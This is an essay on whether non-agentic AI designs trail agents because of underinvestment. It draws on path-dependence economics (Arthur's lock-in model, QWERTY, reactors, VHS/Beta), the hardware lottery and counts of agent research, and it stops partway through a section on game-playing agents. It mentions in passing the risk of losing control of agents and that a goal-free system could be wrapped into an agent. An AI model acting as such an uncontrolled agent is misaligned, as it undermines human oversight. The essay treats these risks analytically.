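# Do Non-Agentic AI Designs Lag Behind Agents Because They Were Neglected?

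## What are non-agentic AI designs, and in what sense do they lag?

Non-agentic designs are artificial intelligence (AI) systems that answer, predict or explain, but have no goals about what happens in the world and take no actions on their own. An AI agent chooses and carries out a sequence of actions toward a goal, with little human input between steps. An agent asked to fix a bug, for instance, will read the files, change the code, run the tests and try again if they fail. The large AI companies now put much of their effort into agents. A smaller group of researchers, many of them worried about losing control of powerful agents, has argued for more than a decade that non-agentic systems could deliver much of the benefit with less risk.

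Among general-purpose systems, agents are ahead of non-agentic designs. This may be because agents are more useful, or because they have received more money, data and attention, and non-agentic designs would have kept pace with the same support. The answer matters to anyone deciding whether to fund non-agentic designs, because more funding can close a gap caused by underfunding but will do much less if customers mostly want work that agents do better.

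### Tools and oracles

Holden Karnofsky, then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, set out the idea of tool AI in a 2012 post, *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*. He had already discussed it in a conversation whose transcript dates from 2011. The post explained why GiveWell would not recommend donations to the institute, a charity concerned with the dangers of superhuman AI. One of his objections was that the institute took for granted that any such AI would be an agent. His counterexample was Google Maps, which computes several routes, scores each by factors such as distance and likely traffic, and displays the best one. Nothing in the program works toward getting the driver onto a particular road, and a driver who dislikes the route can change a setting and get another.

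A tool AI, in Karnofsky's sense, gives people information or options and leaves decisions and actions to them. Both a tool and an agent start with a data set D and calculate the action A that would maximise some parameter P. The agent then executes A, while the tool summarises the calculation for the user, including what A is, what would probably follow from it and which other actions also scored well. Karnofsky thought that in most or all modern software, programmers could separate the calculation from whatever comes after it, and so could replace "execute" with "summarise" without losing any of the calculation. He found it intuitive that the same would hold for far more intelligent systems, though he was not highly confident of it. Because collecting data is itself an action, he specified that a tool takes D as fixed and, where more data would help, reports what to collect and why.

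Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012), in *Thinking inside the box*, define an oracle as an AI that does not act in the world except by answering questions. They concluded that even a superintelligence restricted in this way would pose considerable control problems. Karnofsky did not want his tools confused with oracles, because the oracle in the discussions he had read was an agent with its own goals, and people relied on confinement to keep it safe. He had a point, since a system with restricted outputs may still have goals. An oracle is a non-agentic design only if it has none.

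The most developed recent proposal is Scientist AI. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) describes it as a system that explains observations and estimates how probable an answer is, but has no goals for what its answers bring about. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio launched the nonprofit LawZero in June 2025 to develop safe designs of this kind (LawZero, 2025).

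### What makes a system an agent

Researchers have no standard definition of an AI agent. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) found that even the leading companies emphasize different things. OpenAI describes systems that "independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", while Anthropic's definition depends on whether a language model directs its own process and use of tools. LawZero's own account, in *The Scientist AI* (Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, 2026), is the most convenient for comparing agents with non-agentic designs. It divides agency into three components, each a matter of degree.

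A system is agentic to the extent that it scores high on affordances, goal-directedness and intelligence. Affordances are the actions open to a system. A weighing scale can only display a weight, whereas a language model with internet access can send emails and run code. Goal-directedness is the capacity to prefer one outcome in the world to another, other things being equal. A chess engine has it because it favours winning over losing. A program that learns to sort pictures into categories purely by fitting the data lacks it, but would acquire a slight preference if its makers counted errors on one category double. Intelligence is the ability to learn, remember and reason. Scientist AI is an attempt to keep the intelligence while restricting the affordances and removing the goals.

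The designs differ in how they would help a company plan a trial of a new drug for a lung disease. A tool AI would use the results of earlier studies to generate several trial designs, score them for cost, length and the chance of detecting a real effect, and display them with their trade-offs. The trial team would pick one, or change a constraint and run the tool again. An oracle would answer the team's questions. If they asked whether the drug will treat the disease (a query much like an example from Fornasiere and colleagues), it would return a probability, and if they asked about a higher dose, it would return another. An agent told to get the trial under way would choose a design, write the protocol, submit it to the regulator, email hospitals to recruit them as sites, and find a replacement for any that declined. All three systems need a good forecast of how patients will respond. The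 agent must also complete a long series of practical steps without making a serious mistake, but it spares the team that work.

*Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025) raises a philosophical difficulty for any such definition, arguing that every system with inputs and outputs fits some description in terms of goals. One could say that a rock has the goal of rolling down a hill. To rule out such cases, an observer needs a further principle, such as counting a system as an agent only if talk of goals helps explain what it does. Borderline cases are therefore a matter of judgement, but this matters little for the comparison here, because a route planner and a program that recruits hospitals differ clearly in agency under any sensible principle.

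The borderline is wide, though, because autonomy comes in degrees. Engineers have graded it for a long time: *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces such scales from a ten-level one for remote-controlled work under the sea to the levels of driving automation that regulators and the car industry use. For AI agents, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, propose five levels and name each after the part that the user plays. They hold the model, its tools and the request constant (the user wants to understand the economic impact of generative AI in the United States since 2022) and vary only the division of labour:

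| User's role | What happens |
|---|---|
| Operator | The user plans and does the research; the system suggests search terms, summarises reports and completes lines of code |
| Collaborator | Both work from a shared plan, and the user can take over the system's part at any time |
| Consultant | The system plans and does the work; the user gives feedback and can pause it, but may have no way to take the controls |
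| Approver | The system turns to the user only when a specified kind of risky step needs permission |
| Observer | The user can only monitor |

The operator level is close to tool AI. Feng and colleagues conclude that autonomy is a design decision separate from capability, so developers can require a very capable system to ask before each step or let a simple one run unattended all day.

In *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) grade systems by how much of the surrounding program the model's output controls. At the lowest level, the program only prints the output. Higher up, the output selects a function to run and supplies its inputs. In a multi-step agent, the output also determines whether the program continues and what it does next. At the highest level, the model writes and executes new code. The same model could be used at several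 of these levels, depending on the surrounding software.

### How developers make a current system

That software comes last in a longer process. Developers first train a neural network on a very large body of text and other data, typically by repeatedly having it predict the next fragment of text and correcting its errors. This produces a foundation model, which is large and can be adapted to many uses, agentic or not. Fornasiere and colleagues note that such a model, as a predictor of human text, is not goal-directed.

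Post-training then shapes how the model behaves. Developers train it on examples of instructions followed well and adjust it toward responses that human raters prefer. They also use reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model attempts a task, a grader scores the attempt, and training makes successful kinds of attempt more likely. The task may be a single mathematics problem or a whole job in a simulated office. Finally, developers write a program that passes the user's request to the model and reads its output. If the output is a command, such as one to open a file, the program runs it, returns the result to the model, and repeats the cycle until the task is finished.

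A system can acquire goals at any point after the first stage. Training on instructions or reinforcement learning can make a model goal-directed. The surrounding program can also do this without further training, by giving the model text that sets a goal. A model that imitates human text will tend to continue as a person with that goal would. The same method works on designs meant to have no goals. Bengio and colleagues warn that a user could turn Scientist AI into an agent by repeatedly asking it what an agent would do next and having a program carry out each answer.

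The 2026 International AI Safety Report found that capability gains increasingly come from post-training, according to heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*. Agents and non-agentic designs can start from the same foundation model, so a neglected design need not start from nothing. But developers tailor post-training to particular uses, and if they tailor it mostly to agents, non-agentic designs can fall behind agents built from the same model.

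### Three kinds of lag

The claim that non-agentic designs lag can mean that they are less capable, that fewer people use and pay for them, or that fewer researchers work on them. The evidence for each is different.

Capability is the hardest to judge. Researchers can give both kinds of system the same questions and compare their answers, but on tasks that require acting, a non-agentic system scores zero by design unless the test measures it together with its user. Scientist AI is also unfinished. In March 2026 Fornasiere and colleagues wrote that much work remained and that each component was being tested at increasing scale. Its lower capability is therefore partly a result of being incomplete, and is poor evidence of how well a finished version would perform.

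Use and revenue are difficult to divide between agentic and non-agentic AI because one product can serve as both. Someone might ask a chatbot about a medicine's side effects, using it much like an oracle, and later have it fill in a form on a website. As recently as February 2025, Bengio and colleagues described the most advanced systems as dialogue systems that planned effectively only over a fairly small number of steps. People have therefore used AI heavily in non-agentic ways. But few people use general-purpose systems deliberately designed without goals, and ordinary chatbots are not such systems, since their post-training normally rewards some responses over others.

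Agents clearly receive more research effort than non-agentic designs, though we lack a figure for the ratio. Bengio and colleagues write that the leading companies are focusing on generalist agents, that much research is going into longer planning, and that private capital supplies the vast majority of AI research investment. They advocate a non-agentic design, so their account might be biased, but others give a similar one. Mitchell and colleagues date the marketing of agents as the next big advance to the end of 2024, and Feng and colleagues list early products from OpenAI, Google and the start-up Cognition. In 2012, by contrast, Karnofsky thought that tools should be the default picture of advanced AI, because practically all software already worked that way. He had also heard the objection that people would build agents anyway, to gain power quickly and get ahead of other teams.

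These lags reinforce one another. Research raises capability, capability attracts users, and their payments fund more research. Even if agents lead on every measure at a given time, that doesn't show which lead came first.

All of this concerns general-purpose systems. In several narrow fields, non-agentic systems lead. A protein-structure model predicts the shape into which a protein will probably fold from its amino acid sequence, and a weather model predicts a later state of the atmosphere from the present one. Neither acts on anything. Bengio and colleagues cite protein structures and the detection of cancer in medical images among the areas where narrow systems already far exceed human competence, and add that such systems can also outperform powerful general systems within their specialties. (Their list also includes chess programs, which have a goal, so a narrow system is not necessarily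 non-agentic.) These successes show that a design without goals can be excellent when only a prediction is needed. They are weaker evidence about work such as running a drug trial, where a forecast is only the first step.

### Intrinsic and accumulated advantage

The intrinsic advantage of agents is the part of their lead that would remain if non-agentic designs had received equal investment. The accumulated advantage is the part that comes from the research, data, tools and use that agents have already had. In a hypothetical case, agents might complete 70 of 100 office jobs to a client's satisfaction, while people working with a tool AI complete 50 in the same time. If equal investment would have brought the tool AI's users up to 65, then 15 of the 20 jobs in the gap are accumulated advantage and 5 are intrinsic.

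Both explanations can be partly true. Bengio and colleagues grant that many of the tasks people perform would require agency, which is a reason to expect agents to have some intrinsic advantage. The essayist Gwern Branwen goes further and argues that agents will be better at thinking as well as acting. Bengio and colleagues also write that competition between companies and between countries selects for more agentic systems. This fits either explanation, since agents may be winning because they are better or because they had a head start. The two explanations may also be hard to separate historically, because a small intrinsic advantage could have attracted the first investors, whose money then produced a much larger accumulated one. Nobody has been able to observe how well a general-purpose non-agentic system performs after equal investment, which would settle the matter.

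## How can a technology win because it started first?

An early lead can become permanent if each adoption of a technology makes it a better choice for the next adopter. Economists call this condition increasing returns, and for a long time they could not predict who would win under it. The Victorian economist Alfred Marshall showed that when several firms with falling costs compete for an industry, one eventually takes all of it, but he could say only that the winner would be whichever "first gets a good start". In the 1980s the economist W. Brian Arthur found a way to study that start by following adopters one at a time. He set out the model in *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (1983) and published its best-known version as *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989).

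Arthur's simplest example is an island where everyone gets a car at about the same time. Drivers don't mind which side of the road they use, as long as everyone else uses the same one. At first some keep left and some keep right. Once one side gets far enough ahead by chance, the remaining drivers join it, and after that nobody can gain by changing sides alone. Even someone who knew every driver's preferences couldn't predict which side would win, because a chance event, such as a dog running into the road on the first morning, might decide it.

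### Arthur's model

Two new technologies, A and B, compete to replace an obsolete one. People come to the market one by one, as their old equipment wears out, and each must choose A or B and keep it. Half of them, the R adopters, naturally prefer A, and the other half, the S adopters, prefer B. Nobody knows the order in which they will arrive, so the sequence of R and S adopters looks like a series of coin tosses.

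Each adopter's payoff is a fixed preference plus a term that grows with the number of people who chose the same technology earlier:

| | Payoff from A | Payoff from B |
|---|---|---|
| R adopter (prefers A) | aR + r·nA | bR + r·nB |
| S adopter (prefers B) | aS + s·nA | bS + s·nB |

Here nA and nB are the numbers of earlier adopters of A and B. For R adopters, aR is larger than bR, and for S adopters, bS is larger than aS. r and s measure how much each earlier adoption is worth to a newcomer, and both are positive under increasing returns.

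Everyone picks the larger payoff. An S adopter will therefore choose A, the technology she likes less, when

aS + s·nA > bS + s·nB, or, rearranged, nA − nB > (bS − aS) / s.

The left side of the second inequality is A's lead, and the right side is her preference gap divided by the value of each earlier adoption. By the same reasoning, R adopters switch to B once B's lead exceeds (aR − bR) / r.

Suppose that an S adopter would value B at 30 and A at 20 if nobody had yet adopted either, and that each earlier adoption of a technology adds 0.5 to its value. She initially prefers B by 10, so the barrier is a lead of 10 / 0.5 = 20 users for A. If A has 60 users and B has 40, A is worth 20 + 30 = 50 to her and B is worth 30 + 20 = 50. Assuming that anyone who is indifferent joins the leader, she chooses A. Every later S adopter does the same, and the R adopters already preferred A, so B never gains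 another user.

Until the lead reaches a barrier, all adopters follow their own preferences. Each R arrival raises A's lead by one and each S arrival lowers it by one, so the lead follows a random walk. If R adopters have the same gap and the same value of r, the contest ends when A's lead reaches +20 or −20. Each step is equally likely to go up or down, so the final lead must on average equal the starting lead. If p is A's chance of winning from a lead of x, then 20p − 20(1 − p) = x, which gives p = (x + 20) / 40. From an even start, each technology wins half the time. From a lead of 10, the leader wins three times in four. A can easily get a lead of 10 by luck, since it needs only 55 of the first 100 adopters to be of type R.

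Arthur proved that under these conditions one technology must eventually take the whole market. If returns are constant (r and s are zero), people follow their tastes and the market settles near an even split. The market also stays divided under diminishing returns, because a technology becomes less attractive as more people adopt it, and newcomers choose the other one. In both cases accidents of timing average out, but under increasing returns they accumulate, so even an observer who knew every preference and payoff couldn't predict the winner.

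The result is also hard to reverse. Once A leads by 100, it is worth 40 more than B even to an S adopter. A subsidy of 5 or 10 for B would no longer change anyone's choice, though it might have decided the outcome at the beginning.

Luck matters more in this example than it often would because preferences are evenly divided. *Arthur's model of competing technologies with increasing returns* includes a formula for unequal populations. If 55% of adopters prefer A and everything else stays the same, A wins about 98% of the time from an even start, and about 87% of the time if B begins with a lead of 10. But if each earlier adoption is worth 5 instead of 0.5, the barrier falls to a lead of 2, and the same majority gives A only about a 60% chance from an even start. Early accidents therefore matter most when returns are strong and preferences are closely balanced. If most buyers of AI would prefer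 an agent to an equally developed tool, the agents' success may owe little to luck, even under increasing returns.

Arthur deliberately kept the model simple. Its adopters cannot wait for a technology to improve, and they ignore what later adopters will do. Nobody owns A or B or sets its price. Arthur also described how both technologies can survive despite increasing returns. This can happen if the gains from learning run out and payoffs level off, or if users have different needs. Two cotton-spinning machines, the ring and the mule, shared the market up to the 1920s because the mule, though less efficient, could spin a wider range of cotton grades.

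Progress in one technology may also improve its rival. Suppose that each adoption of A adds 0.5 to A's payoff and 0.4 to B's, and each adoption of B does the reverse. Each adoption then gives its own technology a net advantage of only 0.1, so the lead needed for lock-in rises from 20 adoptions to 100. If the benefits spilled over completely, no lead would be large enough. These spillovers matter for AI because agents and non-agentic designs can start from the same foundation model.

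### Where increasing returns come from

Earlier adoptions can make a technology more attractive to new users for several reasons. Its makers learn about faults from users and correct them in the next version. Arthur gives the example of supersonic aircraft, which improved rapidly once the designs had been flown. Other businesses provide complementary goods, such as films for a video recorder or garages for a car, once there are enough customers. Users may also benefit directly from one another's choices, which is called a network effect. *Path Dependence*, an encyclopedia entry on economic history, uses the example of a railway, which gains more from a track gauge if more connecting railways share it. Finally, people may choose a technology because they expect it to prevail.

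Some technologies become less attractive as they spread. Hydroelectric power grows costlier because builders use the best dam sites first.

Direct network effects are probably weak for AI designs. Two companies can use different designs without the trouble that two railways with different gauges have where their lines meet. Learning and complementary goods are more plausible sources of a lasting lead.

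### The QWERTY keyboard

The QWERTY keyboard is the most famous supposed case of a technology that won by starting first. As Arthur tells it, Christopher Sholes found in 1873 that his typewriter jammed when he arranged the keys in alphabetical order. After much experiment, he settled on a layout in which the typing bars for most words came up from different directions. The Remington factory in New York built about a thousand of these machines. Employers bought them, typists learned the layout, teachers taught it, and other manufacturers copied it. August Dvorak introduced a rival layout in 1932 that was 35% faster by some reports, but few people adopted it.

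The economic historian Paul David made the keyboard a standard example with *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (1985). In his account, nobody trains on Dvorak's keyboard because the machines are hard to find, and they are hard to find because nobody trains on them. He repeated a claim that typists who switched would recover the cost of retraining within ten days of starting work. He concluded that the industry had standardised too early on the wrong system and that decentralised decisions had kept it there.

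The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis attacked this history in a 1990 article, pointing to experiments in which neither layout had a clear advantage. If that is right, retraining isn't worth its cost and keeping QWERTY isn't irrational. The ten-day figure is also hard to believe because, if it were right, an employer could have retrained a room full of typists and been making a profit within a fortnight, without waiting for the rest of the industry.

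Later work by the economist Neil Kay supports part of each account. In *Separating Myth from Probability* (2011), he used probability theory and simple search experiments to test stories about the keyboard's origin, and found strong support for the claim that particular historical circumstances shaped it. In *Lock in, Path Dependence, and the Internationalization of QWERTY* (2013), he argued that QWERTY and its foreign variants, such as the French AZERTY, were highly efficient adaptations to the needs and technical problems of their settings. These findings are compatible because historical circumstances can determine which layout wins without the winner being bad. There is fairly good evidence that history mattered, but only weak evidence that typists lost much by it.

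Laboratory evidence also gives reason to doubt confident claims of lock-in to inferior products. Jane Takes On History's *Battle of the Keys* (2021) describes experiments from 2009 in which the economists Tanjim Hossain and John Morgan looked for markets that stayed with an inferior product and found none. The evidence is limited, though, because people in a laboratory market have no factories to scrap or workforce to retrain.

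### Light-water reactors

Nuclear power is a closer parallel to AI than keyboard layouts are, because reactor designs improve with engineering effort and operating experience. Most power reactors are light-water reactors, which use ordinary water to cool the core. Other designs use gas or heavy water, which contains a heavier form of hydrogen. In the first years of civilian nuclear power, gas-cooled reactors looked likely to dominate, according to NEI Magazine's *Pressuring light water*.

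*Nuclear Power Reactors* (1990), by the economist Robin Cowan, uses this history to illustrate lock-in. It argues that light-water reactors dominate largely because they were adopted early and developed heavily, although some consider other technologies better. The US Navy had used light-water reactors in submarines, so the design already had a working record when electricity companies began to buy. NEI Magazine also attributes the choice largely to factors outside the technology. A navy and an electricity company have different priorities, so the submarine record was only partial evidence that the design suited power plants.

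Offsetting Behaviour's *Path dependence* (2011), a blog post by a sceptic of the QWERTY story, accepts that there is a reasonable case for lock-in among reactors. It then applies the questions that Liebowitz and Margolis had raised, including whether the chosen reactor was in fact worse. That is difficult to answer because the rival reactors never received comparable development, so no one can observe what they would have cost after it. The history is stronger evidence that a head start can carry over from one use to another than that the better reactor lost.

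### Three degrees of path dependence

Much of this dispute depends on what people mean by path dependence. In *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History*, Liebowitz and Margolis (1995) distinguish three claims and explain them using the contest between the VHS and Beta home video formats.

First-degree path dependence means only that an early choice has lasting effects. If VHS and Beta were equally good and VHS won by accident, the accident left nobody worse off. In second-degree path dependence, the choice turns out to be worse than an alternative, but nobody could have known this at the time. For example, early buyers might have chosen VHS sensibly, and Beta might then have improved in a way no one foresaw. Third-degree path dependence requires an avoidable mistake. Someone knew, or could have found out, that another option was worth more even after the cost of reaching it, and people had a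 feasible way to reach it but did not take it.

Liebowitz and Margolis regard only the third degree as a market failure, because a market has failed only if some available arrangement would have done better. If the knowledge needed to choose better did not exist at the time, no company, buyer or government could have acted on it. The cost of switching also counts. If persuading every owner of a video recorder to switch would cost more than the switch is worth, staying put is efficient, even if people regret the original choice.

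They then test how easily a third-degree case could arise, using an example of Arthur's in which everyone has the same preferences. The first adopter would get a payoff of 10 from technology A and 4 from technology B, but B improves faster and becomes the better choice after thirty adoptions. If early adopters consider only their own payoffs, they all choose A, so nobody develops B and A stays ahead. A wins because it is better at the beginning, not because of luck.

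The outcome depends heavily on what adopters know. Liebowitz and Margolis argue that if adopters know all the payoffs and expect more than thirty people to adopt, everyone choosing B is stable. This is true, but everyone choosing A may also be stable, because anyone who expects the others to choose A would lose by choosing B alone. Knowing the payoffs doesn't guarantee the better outcome unless people can also coordinate. Arthur concluded in 1989 that rational expectations about later choices can make lock-in worse.

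Liebowitz and Margolis reply that coordination can be profitable. Someone who owned B, for instance through a patent, could pay early adopters to choose it and recover the money from later ones. In their example, two sites compete for an expected 100 firms. The owner of the better site could profitably spend up to 2,090 on attracting them, compared with 1,450 for the owner of the other. Third-degree lock-in therefore requires people who know which option is better but pass up the profit, and adopters who know little beyond the payoff from the next choice. Liebowitz and Margolis call these conditions very restrictive.

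The contest between the formats supports their doubts. Sony began selling its Betamax recorder in April 1975 and had the American market almost to itself for nearly two years. VHS recorders used a larger cassette and could record for longer. RCA began selling them in the summer of 1977 with a four-hour recording time, and within months VHS was outselling Beta in the United States. In Liebowitz and Margolis's account, VHS overcame Betamax's early lead because customers valued the longer recording time, although people often cite VHS as an inferior product that won through increasing returns.

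### What a claim of lock-in would require for AI

It is much easier to show that agents have an accumulated advantage than that AI has locked in to the wrong design. In the earlier office-jobs example, most of the gap came from unequal investment, but agents would still have been ahead with equal investment. A funder could narrow that gap even though the market had picked the more useful design.

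Showing that agents are locked in requires evidence that adoption makes them more attractive relative to non-agentic designs. Evidence that AI in general improves with use is not enough, because improvements shared by both designs favor neither. The effect must also be large compared with users' preferences, and it must not have levelled off already. If it is small, different users may keep choosing different designs.

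The claim also depends on a comparison nobody has yet made, between agents and a non-agentic design that has had similar development. The non-agentic design would have to be worth more to its users, or to society, by more than the cost of switching, which includes retraining staff, rewriting software and persuading other parties to move at the same time. A forecast by the design's own developers that it would do better with more money is weak evidence of this.

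A third-degree claim also requires that someone had good reason to believe in the neglected design when the choice was made, or has it now. Bengio and his colleagues have given arguments for Scientist AI, but its merits at scale are still unknown. If it eventually proves better, the earlier concentration on agents may turn out to be a second-degree case, which people regret but could not have been expected to avoid. The case would become third-degree if good evidence emerged and developers stayed with agents even though switching was feasible and worthwhile.

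Finally, anyone who makes this claim must explain why no investor has made money from the better design. The argument from ownership is weaker for AI than for video recorders. If non-agentic designs do make AI safer, most of that benefit would go to people who never buy the product, and an owner cannot charge them for it. Private investors could therefore neglect a design that is better for society even if they fully understood its merits. That would be a market failure, but it could occur without any head start. Buyers and developers who ignored risks to others would have favoured agents even if both designs had started at the same time with the same funding.

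## Have past AI methods won or lost because of where investment went?

Today's leading AI systems are neural networks, a method that most AI researchers neglected for decades. A neural network consists of many simple connected units, and it learns by changing the strength of the connections to reduce its errors. From the 1960s to the mid-1980s, mainstream research concentrated on symbolic AI, in which programmers write down facts and rules for a computer to reason with. Neural networks are therefore the obvious test of whether a method can fall behind for lack of support and whether it can recover.

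### The hardware lottery

Sara Hooker, then a researcher at Google, argues in *The Hardware Lottery* (2020) that a research idea can win because it suits the available hardware and software, and not because it is better than its rivals. She calls this winning the hardware lottery. Her main example of an idea that lost is the deep neural network, which has many layers of units. By her account, researchers had most of the necessary parts by the end of the 1980s. They had invented backpropagation, the procedure for working out how much each connection contributed to an error, in 1963 and reinvented it twice. But the field took about three more decades to accept deep networks as promising.

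Hooker attributes much of the delay to processors. Training a neural network is mostly multiplying large tables of numbers, and most of these multiplications are independent, so a suitable machine can do thousands at once. The standard processor, or CPU, ran its instructions in sequence and fetched data through a single channel, which deep networks quickly overloaded. Researchers were already calling for parallel machines in the early 1980s, but most of the specialised AI computers that companies built were for symbolic programs, and the few chips designed for neural networks had no consumer market to fund their development.

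The right hardware eventually came from video games. Graphics processors (GPUs) draw images by doing many simple calculations in parallel, and in the 2000s researchers began using them to train neural networks. In 2012 a Google team used 16,000 CPU cores to train a network that recognised cats. A year later, another team solved the same task with two CPU cores and four GPUs.

Software had also favoured the symbolic approach. Until the mid-1990s, AI students were expected to master LISP or Prolog, programming languages that handle logical expressions well but make neural networks awkward to write. Good software for neural networks became available only in the 2000s.

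This is strong evidence that tools can hold back a good idea, but it is less clear how much of the delay came from neglect. The computers of 1990 would have been far too slow for networks of today's size, whatever anyone had funded. More money might have produced parallel chips sooner, but researchers also had to wait for computing in general to become cheaper. Hooker acknowledges that it is hard to tell whether an idea would have succeeded on different hardware.

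We also know that neural networks deserved more support because they recovered. Other neglected methods might have worked equally well with suitable chips, but if they never got them, we can't identify them. The history therefore shows that a method can survive neglect, but not how often that happens. The recovery also took three decades, so it offers little reassurance to someone who favours non-agentic designs because agents may become dangerous within a few years.

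Hooker thought that unusual ideas were becoming less likely to find suitable hardware, because chip makers now design processors around the calculations that existing neural networks use most. She cites capsule networks, an alternative design for recognising images, which run reasonably well on CPUs but very slowly on GPUs and similar chips. A new generation of chip typically cost $30–80 million and took two to three years to develop, so few people could afford to build one for an untested idea.

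This handicap would apply to a non-agentic design only if it needed an unusual kind of network. A forecasting tool built on an ordinary foundation model runs on the same chips as an agent built on that model, so neither has a hardware advantage.

### Did company money narrow AI research?

Deep learning, the use of deep neural networks, took over much of AI in the 2010s, with large technology companies among its main backers. In *A narrowing of AI research?*, Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Statholoupoulos (2022) examined whether the range of research shrank as a result. They started with 1.84 million papers posted up to August 2020 on arXiv, an online archive where scientists share papers before peer review, and used subject categories and vocabulary to pick out those on AI. An algorithm then sorted words that tended to occur in the same abstracts into 750 groups. The researchers discarded 193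 groups that were too generic or too hard to interpret and treated the rest as topics. A single paper could cover several topics, such as robotics and computer vision.

They measured diversity in three ways. The first was how evenly papers were spread across topics. The second was how different the topics were, regardless of how many papers each had. The third, the Rao-Stirling index, combines the two by multiplying the shares of each pair of topics by the distance between them. Topics that rarely appear in the same paper are far apart. For example, if a field is split equally between two topics at a distance of 0.8, the pair contributes 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.2. If one topic grows to 90% of the field, the contribution falls to 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.072. If the split stays equal but the topics are more similar, at a distance of 0.1, the contribution falls to 0.025.

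On the first and third measures, diversity rose strongly after 2012 and stagnated from about 2017. The second measure rose earlier and more smoothly. The early rise is hard to reconcile with a simple account of narrowing, because it happened while deep learning was spreading. Researchers were applying the new method to many problems, and the range stopped growing only later.

Klinger and colleagues also found that research involving companies was less diverse than other research on every measure, even in samples of equal size. Companies published relatively more on recommendation systems, advertising and computing hardware, while universities published more on health, ethics and law. The difference was less certain when the researchers compared 188 individual organisations. Their twelve estimates on the first and third measures all showed companies as narrower, but only three were clearly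 distinguishable from zero. Some leading American universities, including MIT and Stanford, were among the narrowest organisations, alongside Google and Microsoft.

Papers involving companies received about twice as many citations on average (26 versus 14), and a gap remained after the researchers allowed for topic and year. Companies also worked most often with the most-cited universities. Companies could therefore have influenced the field's direction while publishing a minority of its papers. But Klinger and colleagues call their analysis descriptive and do not claim that company money caused the stagnation. Companies may have entered the areas that were already progressing fastest.

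Economic incentives also give us reason to expect too little variety. Klinger and colleagues cite a model by the economist Daron Acemoglu in which each researcher has a strong incentive to work on the leading technology, even though everyone would benefit if some people kept working on an alternative. Those people would have to do the work, but most of the benefit would go to others.

The study can't show whether non-agentic designs have suffered in this way, because its data end in 2020 and it focuses mainly on the dominance of deep learning, which both agents and non-agentic designs now use. It does show that companies were over-represented in reinforcement learning, the method laboratories used at the time to train agents to play games.

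### The software engineering lottery

In *When Digitalization Transforms Itself* (2026), the computer scientist Ina Schieferdecker extends Hooker's idea by proposing a "software engineering lottery", in which companies' existing skills, documents and working methods influence which kinds of AI agent succeed. A company may buy a powerful coding agent and get little from it because the company's specifications are vague and it has few automatic tests. Once the company has improved both, trained its staff to supervise agents and connected its systems to a particular agent framework (the software that runs an agent and links it to tools), it has reason to stay with that framework.

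Schieferdecker's argument is conceptual, and she doesn't measure the size of the effect. Her argument is also mainly about competition among agent systems. Some of the investment would help a non-agentic rival too, since a good set of tests catches errors in code whether an agent wrote it or a programmer wrote it with a tool's suggestions. Other investments, such as systems that control what an agent may do without permission, are of little use to a company that has no agents. The software engineering lottery therefore gives agents an accumulated advantage over non-agentic designs only through investments like these.

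### How much research now goes to agents?

The best available count covers papers that introduce or update benchmarks, which are standard tests for comparing AI systems. Wang (2026), in *What Do We Expect from LLMs?*, started with about 1.15 million papers on arXiv from January 2022 to August 2026. A simple classifier selected the likeliest papers each month, and a language model then read their abstracts and the full text of those that passed. This left 14,767 papers proposing tests for large language models (LLMs) or for systems built on them. The language model labelled a paper as testing agents if the systems took actions with tools or in an environment. Comparing the same months of each year gives the following figures:

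| January to August | Benchmark papers | Papers testing agents | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 1,683 | 152 | 9.0% |
| 2025 | 3,284 | 428 | 13.0% |
| 2026 | 5,734 | 1,624 | 28.3% |

Over the same period, the share of papers testing systems that only submit an answer or a finished piece of work fell from 92.8% to 75.8%, though a paper could count in both groups. The number of these papers still nearly tripled because the field grew so fast. Wang checked 100 papers and confirmed that 99 belonged in the collection, but did not test whether the labels for agents were accurate. The rise in agent papers would remain even if 5% of those labels were wrong.

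So most new benchmarks still test systems on their answers. But many of these systems are ordinary chatbots, so this doesn't mean that most research supports non-agentic designs in the sense used here. As recently as 2024, fewer than one in ten new benchmarks tested agents. If benchmark papers reflect research more broadly, much of the research behind current agents is recent.

Other counts are rougher. PIRA Blog's *What ICLR 2026 Is Really About* (2026) classified 1,533 of 5,410 posters at ICLR, a major machine-learning conference, as related to agents or their security, which is also 28.3%. The total is close to the 5,357 accepted papers that ICLR (2026) lists, but the blog doesn't explain how it identified the topics. Only 750 of the conference's language-model papers involved agents or tool use, so the larger figure probably includes a lot of robotics and traditional reinforcement learning,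 where "agent" has long been a standard term. Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) report in *The 2025 AI Agent Index* that more than twice as many papers mentioned "AI agent" or "agentic AI" in 2025 as in the previous five years combined, though some of that increase may be a change in vocabulary.

The only funding figure for agentic AI seems to be a forecast. The technology investor Prosus and the data company Dealroom predicted that agentic AI would receive 10% of AI funding in 2025, or about $6.7 billion, as Entrepreneur reported. Prosus is not a neutral forecaster, because it invests in AI and was planning to use agents throughout its own business. The prediction also implies total AI funding of only $67 billion. The OECD's *AI firms capture 61 percent of global venture capital in 2025* (2026) reports $194 billion for American companies alone, or about 75% of the world total. That implies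 a world total of nearly $260 billion, about four times the Prosus and Dealroom figure, so the two totals must cover different things.

Even an accurate count of venture capital would leave out what Google or Microsoft spends on agents from its own revenue. The money that goes to developers such as OpenAI would also be hard to divide between agents and non-agentic systems, because a foundation model can be used to build either.

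### From game-playing agents to text prediction

Today's agents mostly don't descend from the agents that laboratories were funding ten years ago, which suggests that early investment didn't decide which methods won. In the 2010s, DeepMind and OpenAI put great effort into agents that learned to play games through reinforcement learning. DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, and OpenAI's agents beat the world champions at the video game Dota 2 in 2019. Games seemed a promising route to general intelligence because scoring is automatic and an agent can play millions of times. In 2016 OpenAI also released Universe, a platform for training agents to operate games and websites with a keyboard and mouse, much as some agents do today.

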